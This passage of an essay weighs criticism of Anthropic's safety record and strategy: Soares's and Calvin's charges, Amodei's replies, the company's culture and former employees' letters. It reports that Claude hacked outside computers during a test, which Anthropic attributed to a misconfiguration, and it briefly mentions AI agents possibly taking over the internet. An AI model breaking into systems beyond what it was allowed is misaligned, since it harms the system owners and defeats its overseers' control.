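Soares, who calls the company's communications "slimy", takes some of his evidence from Amodei's interviews. In September the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, insisting that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. Coxon rejected this almost at once, and his resignation post had said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Amodei came closest to answering Cooper when he said that the chance of things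 going wrong was "not all that high".

Amodei was plainly evasive, but he was not hiding a secret. He had signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction, and a month after the interview Anthropic warned investors about existential risk in its public S-1. By the time of the interview, Anthropic had sent regulators its draft prospectus, which gave Amodei a reason to be careful on television but hardly justified misdescribing Coxon's complaint. The evasion matters because politicians are more likely to restrain AI companies if voters ask them to, and far more voters watch television than read Amodei's essays.

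Nobody does everything in their power, so a more usable version of Soares's duty might be to work as hard at ending the race as at winning it. In January Anthropic clearly did not do this. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* summarised Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as a warning that AI might kill everyone, combined with advice not to take this "too seriously" or call for anything "too costly". Amodei's position then changed considerably, and by the end of November he wanted the government to be able to block the training of a dangerous model. But in between, his lobbyists gave Congress a bill that would have made this difficult.

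Soares charges that Amodei does not act sensibly given his own view of the danger, so the charge depends on what that view is. The LessWrong post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* suggests that Amodei expects something less extreme than Soares does. Its author says that several employees confirmed Amodei was less convinced of superintelligence than they were, and that none had objected that he does expect to live to see Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that would capture most of a star's energy. If the post is right, Amodei's moderate response may fit what he expects.

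This is second-hand evidence, and the author concedes that the post isn't very well written. It also doesn't help Amodei much, because in September he wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. People can think that calls for drastic action without believing in Dyson spheres.

### Two lists of nine

A month before Soares's essay, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked what kind of company Anthropic had become and listed nine things that worried him. Amodei replied graciously with his own list, writing that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". Mowshowitz reproduces the reply and summarises both lists.

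| Calvin's examples | Amodei's answer | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| An in-house chip team, $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that predates his call for a slower pace | He does not dispute them, and METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025 |
| A safety policy with no commitment to stop alone | The company needs flexibility | The published versions confirm the change |
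| A second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" | The company needs flexibility | Calvin says it has no binding rules on models used inside the company |
| A letter to Congress that blamed a "misconfiguration" when Claude hacked outsiders | Anthropic could have handled it better | Anthropic later backed away from the letter |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Anthropic could have handled it better | He still defends the idea behind it |
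| The draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled it better | His November principles reverse its most criticised provisions |

The compliance framework has attracted less attention than the safety policy, but it may matter more in court. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a company puts its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its legal commitments in a weaker document, it may be able to break those promises without breaking the law. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate framework of this kind. A company could reasonably want this flexibility while it is still learning which rules work, but a company that didn't want anyone to enforce its promises would want it too.

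The letter to Congress looks worst when compared with the founders' own ideas. They left OpenAI believing that AI models are hard to control because developers grow them more than they build them. Yet Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. A badly configured test can explain how Claude could reach a real computer. It does not by itself explain why Claude broke in, although Claude might have honestly mistaken the real network for part of the exercise. Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming the configuration, because engineers can correct that quickly, while nobody yet knows how to correct a model's goals reliably.

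Amodei's own examples are things that he says cost Anthropic money or political support and made AI safer.

| Amodei's examples | Likely cost to Anthropic | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 | Goodwill in Washington | Anthropic endorsed the bill about 13 months before his reply, just outside the year he was discussing |
| Strict safeguards against biological weapons | Customers whose harmless work the filters block | Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its filters |
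| Delaying Mythos | Lost sales | Its own researchers could keep using the model |
| The June essay that called for a strong federal law | Political friction | The September draft bill was weaker |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Government work and a long court case | Its limits covered only two uses |
| Supporting controls on chip exports | Unclear | The controls also hold back Chinese competitors |
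| Refusing to sell to companies based in China | Revenue | Outsiders can't easily check how much |
| Long reports on its models and their risks | Staff time and embarrassment | METR found that the August report understated how fast research was speeding up |
| Giving about 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund | About $70 billion at the offer price | The gift does nothing to slow the race |

The biological safeguards probably have the clearest benefit for the public. Amodei says Anthropic has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. If even one was serious, blocking it may have justified the filters.

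Outside evidence also supports the claim about Mythos. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* reports that a leak revealed Anthropic was holding back a model that was larger than any in its Opus series and that it thought was a big step up in hacking ability. The company did not choose when the news came out, so it can hardly have invented the model to look responsible.

Supporting export controls is harder to count as a sacrifice, because the controls may help Anthropic commercially. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for supporting them while OpenAI was ceasing to. Manthorpe, in *Notes on Anthropic*, recalls that during President Trump's visit to China, the company published a forceful paper arguing that America should stop China from competing in AI. "Normal companies don't do this!" he writes. He thinks it is misleading to call Anthropic ethical, because it is unusual for having beliefs about subjects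 such as risk, the state and geopolitics. The distinction is useful because a company can make real sacrifices for its beliefs, and so live up to its ideals, while being wrong about China.

Amodei thinks his examples "far outweigh" Calvin's, but the two lists are hard to weigh against each other because they are mostly about different things. Calvin's first four examples concern how fast Anthropic builds AI. Most of Amodei's concern misuse, politics or openness, and none shows the company slowing its own research. Even if his examples are accurate and reflect well on Anthropic, they don't answer the charge that it builds AI too fast.

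He would have had a better answer a month later, after Anthropic delayed training its next model and announced its 14-day wait. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, adds that the company has moved a substantial number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. This may be the most meaningful of the three steps, because those researchers stop advancing capabilities at least while they stay in their new jobs, whereas the same people can resume the same work after a short wait.

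### Better than the others, and still not enough

Mowshowitz begins *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by calling Anthropic "a frustrating company". He does not think any of the decisions on Amodei's list were "nefarious schemes", but he holds that Anthropic can be the best company available and still not be good enough.

Even if AI safety turns out to be mostly a matter of care and good management, Mowshowitz writes, Anthropic has "some non-excellent operations to fix". Soon afterwards, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that friendly hackers, who break into systems to test their security, had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat system, through weaknesses in other companies' software. Anthropic can fix that sort of failure with money and attention, but nobody knows whether those would be enough to control superintelligence.

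This middle position has practical consequences. A week after calling Anthropic's draft bill unacceptable, Mowshowitz praised Amodei for answering Calvin at length and asked for "more like this please, from everyone". A company that gets credit for good decisions has a reason to make more of them. Holly Elmore would object that the credit adds to the reputation she considers dangerous. Mowshowitz's approach makes more sense if Anthropic still responds to criticism. Its changes between October and November suggest that it does, although critics can't prove they caused those changes.

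The fullest defence of Anthropic's strategy that November came from someone who rejects it. On the 29th, CA23, a pseudonymous writer, inferred from the company's behaviour that it is following something like Alexander's Plan C, racing ahead and then pausing to spend its lead on safety research. After that it would let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", meaning one drastic step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 offers several arguments for this plan:

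- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other people have a complete plan for it.
- Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use.
- Commercial success gives the company much more influence over policy.
- The strategy might be the best one available if there is almost no risk that AI will turn out misaligned.
- People today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.

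The claim about ordinary use is the easiest to check, and customers have some reason to care about it, but good behaviour from today's models is only weak evidence about superintelligence. The last two arguments fit badly with the founders' ideals. The founders started Anthropic because they thought AI was dangerous and hard to control, so they can't use a defence that works only if there is almost no danger. And a company that gathers power on the grounds that other people are not moral enough to have it would be doing exactly what Hendrycks accuses Anthropic of.

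Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, had offered a simpler defence in August, when public opinion was already turning against the company. He noticed that people now heard self-interest in nearly everything Anthropic said, assuming, for example, that it was lukewarm about open models to protect its business. He asked what would follow if the company was right. That possibility is a good reason not to dismiss Anthropic's warnings, but a weaker defence of its conduct, because the more accurate the warnings are, the more Anthropic has to do to satisfy Soares.

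### What the staff believe

The founders' ideals now depend on more than 5,000 employees, most of whom joined long after 2021. Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, and reports that Anthropic has at times struggled to maintain its safety culture as it has grown. Five people are a small sample, and people who leave a company are more likely to be unhappy with it. The July letter on slowing automated AI research gives a broader picture, since 533 Anthropic employees signed it. They were about a tenth of the staff, and the letter doesn't show what the rest think.

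Amodei works hard to keep the staff together. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on how he leads them with essays, long Slack memos and twice-monthly company-wide talks, jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests". The Post credits him with establishing "a constellation of beliefs".

Shared beliefs can help a company keep to an expensive decision, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, because the staff understand why the company is losing money. But shared beliefs also make it harder for employees to notice a mistake they all make. If Amodei is wrong about how much safer Anthropic is than OpenAI, he has given the wrong answer to thousands of employees who trust him.

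Steven Adler told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". This is fair as far as the community's leaders are concerned, since several of them signed the statement. But not everyone in the community has abandoned Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character. He knew the case for worrying about AI well, having led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

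Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remained true to its vision. Investors have settled whether it can succeed commercially. Critics dispute whether it is careful enough, and the spokesperson gave no example that might persuade them.

### What two former employees think went wrong

Some thoughtful criticism comes from former Anthropic employees who still think well of their colleagues. Ivan Vendrov worked there about three years ago. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) imagines the founders deciding to study the dangers of AI and share what they learned with governments and the public, without seeking power for themselves. He argues that the company they created instead seeks power, as long as doing so doesn't make its people look like the bad guys.

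He says Anthropic's staff want to look good to themselves, to each other and to history, and that the company makes serious sacrifices for this. He doesn't accuse them of faking goodness to fool outsiders. He attributes their focus on looking good to the company's size, because a thousand people can't easily coordinate on something as complicated as doing good but can coordinate on a short phrase such as "we are the good guys". He says that when he was there, the policy team aimed to become the American government's most trusted adviser on AI. He regards that as a bid for a large share of state power, even though advisers have no authority to give orders.

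Vendrov's theory would explain both lists from October. Anthropic would spend heavily on computing power, which makes it stronger, and refuse the Pentagon's terms, which makes it look good. But a theory that explains such different decisions is hard to test. The best evidence against it would be a decision that reduced Anthropic's power and earned it no admiration, and outsiders are unlikely to hear about many of those. His remedy is also hard to apply. He thinks doing good means loving something specific, such as a person, a tree or a nation, and helping it flourish. OpenAI fails that standard too, as he says, and so would most organisations that hope to benefit humanity.

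Shaya Zarkesh's account is more specific and more recent. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a team that built tools for its researchers, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter on 26 November. Zarkesh credits Amodei with "an immense care for the world" but says this care is part of the problem, because people who believe their company will do more good than its competitors come to see keeping it ahead as an altruistic duty and almost any safety rule that slows it down as a luxury.

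Zarkesh thinks this explains how the strategy drifted. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do any research on making models more capable. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to want progress towards recursive self-improvement. Outsiders still argue about whether Anthropic ever promised not to accelerate the frontier. Some say that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, understood this as an explicit policy, while others reply that his impression doesn't show that Anthropic made a commitment. Companies can change their minds for good reasons, so the drift is suspicious mainly because every change Zarkesh describes let Anthropic go faster.

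The letter also gives a smaller example. Anthropic decided to end zero data retention, under which it keeps no copy of what certain business customers send to Claude, but then reversed that decision. Keeping copies would make misuse easier to investigate, but many businesses don't want an AI company to store their secrets. Zarkesh believes Anthropic gave up a safety measure because of competition, though protecting customers' privacy is also a legitimate reason for the reversal.

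Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. The company justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead, and the better its staff think of OpenAI, the weaker that justification becomes. Zarkesh felt this personally, and found it "deeply unsettling" to consider that work done with pride might have made the world worse. Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's hostility to its competitors and to China has made it harder for companies and countries to agree to slow down.

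The distrust may still be justified. Anthropic's founders had worked with Sam Altman and may have judged him correctly, and without Anthropic, OpenAI would face one less serious competitor. Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has sped up the race is also hard to test, since nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. But the argument identifies a belief that Anthropic's staff should check with particular care, because so much of what they do depends on it.

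They can now check it. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. A lower figure usually means a more capable model, so companies could agree on how quickly the figure may fall. Laboratories normally guard these numbers closely. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone else would do the same.

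The measure is crude because two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, depending on the further training and filters their developers add. Zarkesh admits this, and also that OpenAI may favour the measure out of self-interest. Anthropic could still publish its own figures, or propose a better measure and accept it even if it helped a competitor. Either would be a real attempt to change the circumstances Soares writes about. If Anthropic declines, it may have sound technical reasons, but Zarkesh worries that even people inside the company may be unable to tell those reasons from a wish to stay ahead.
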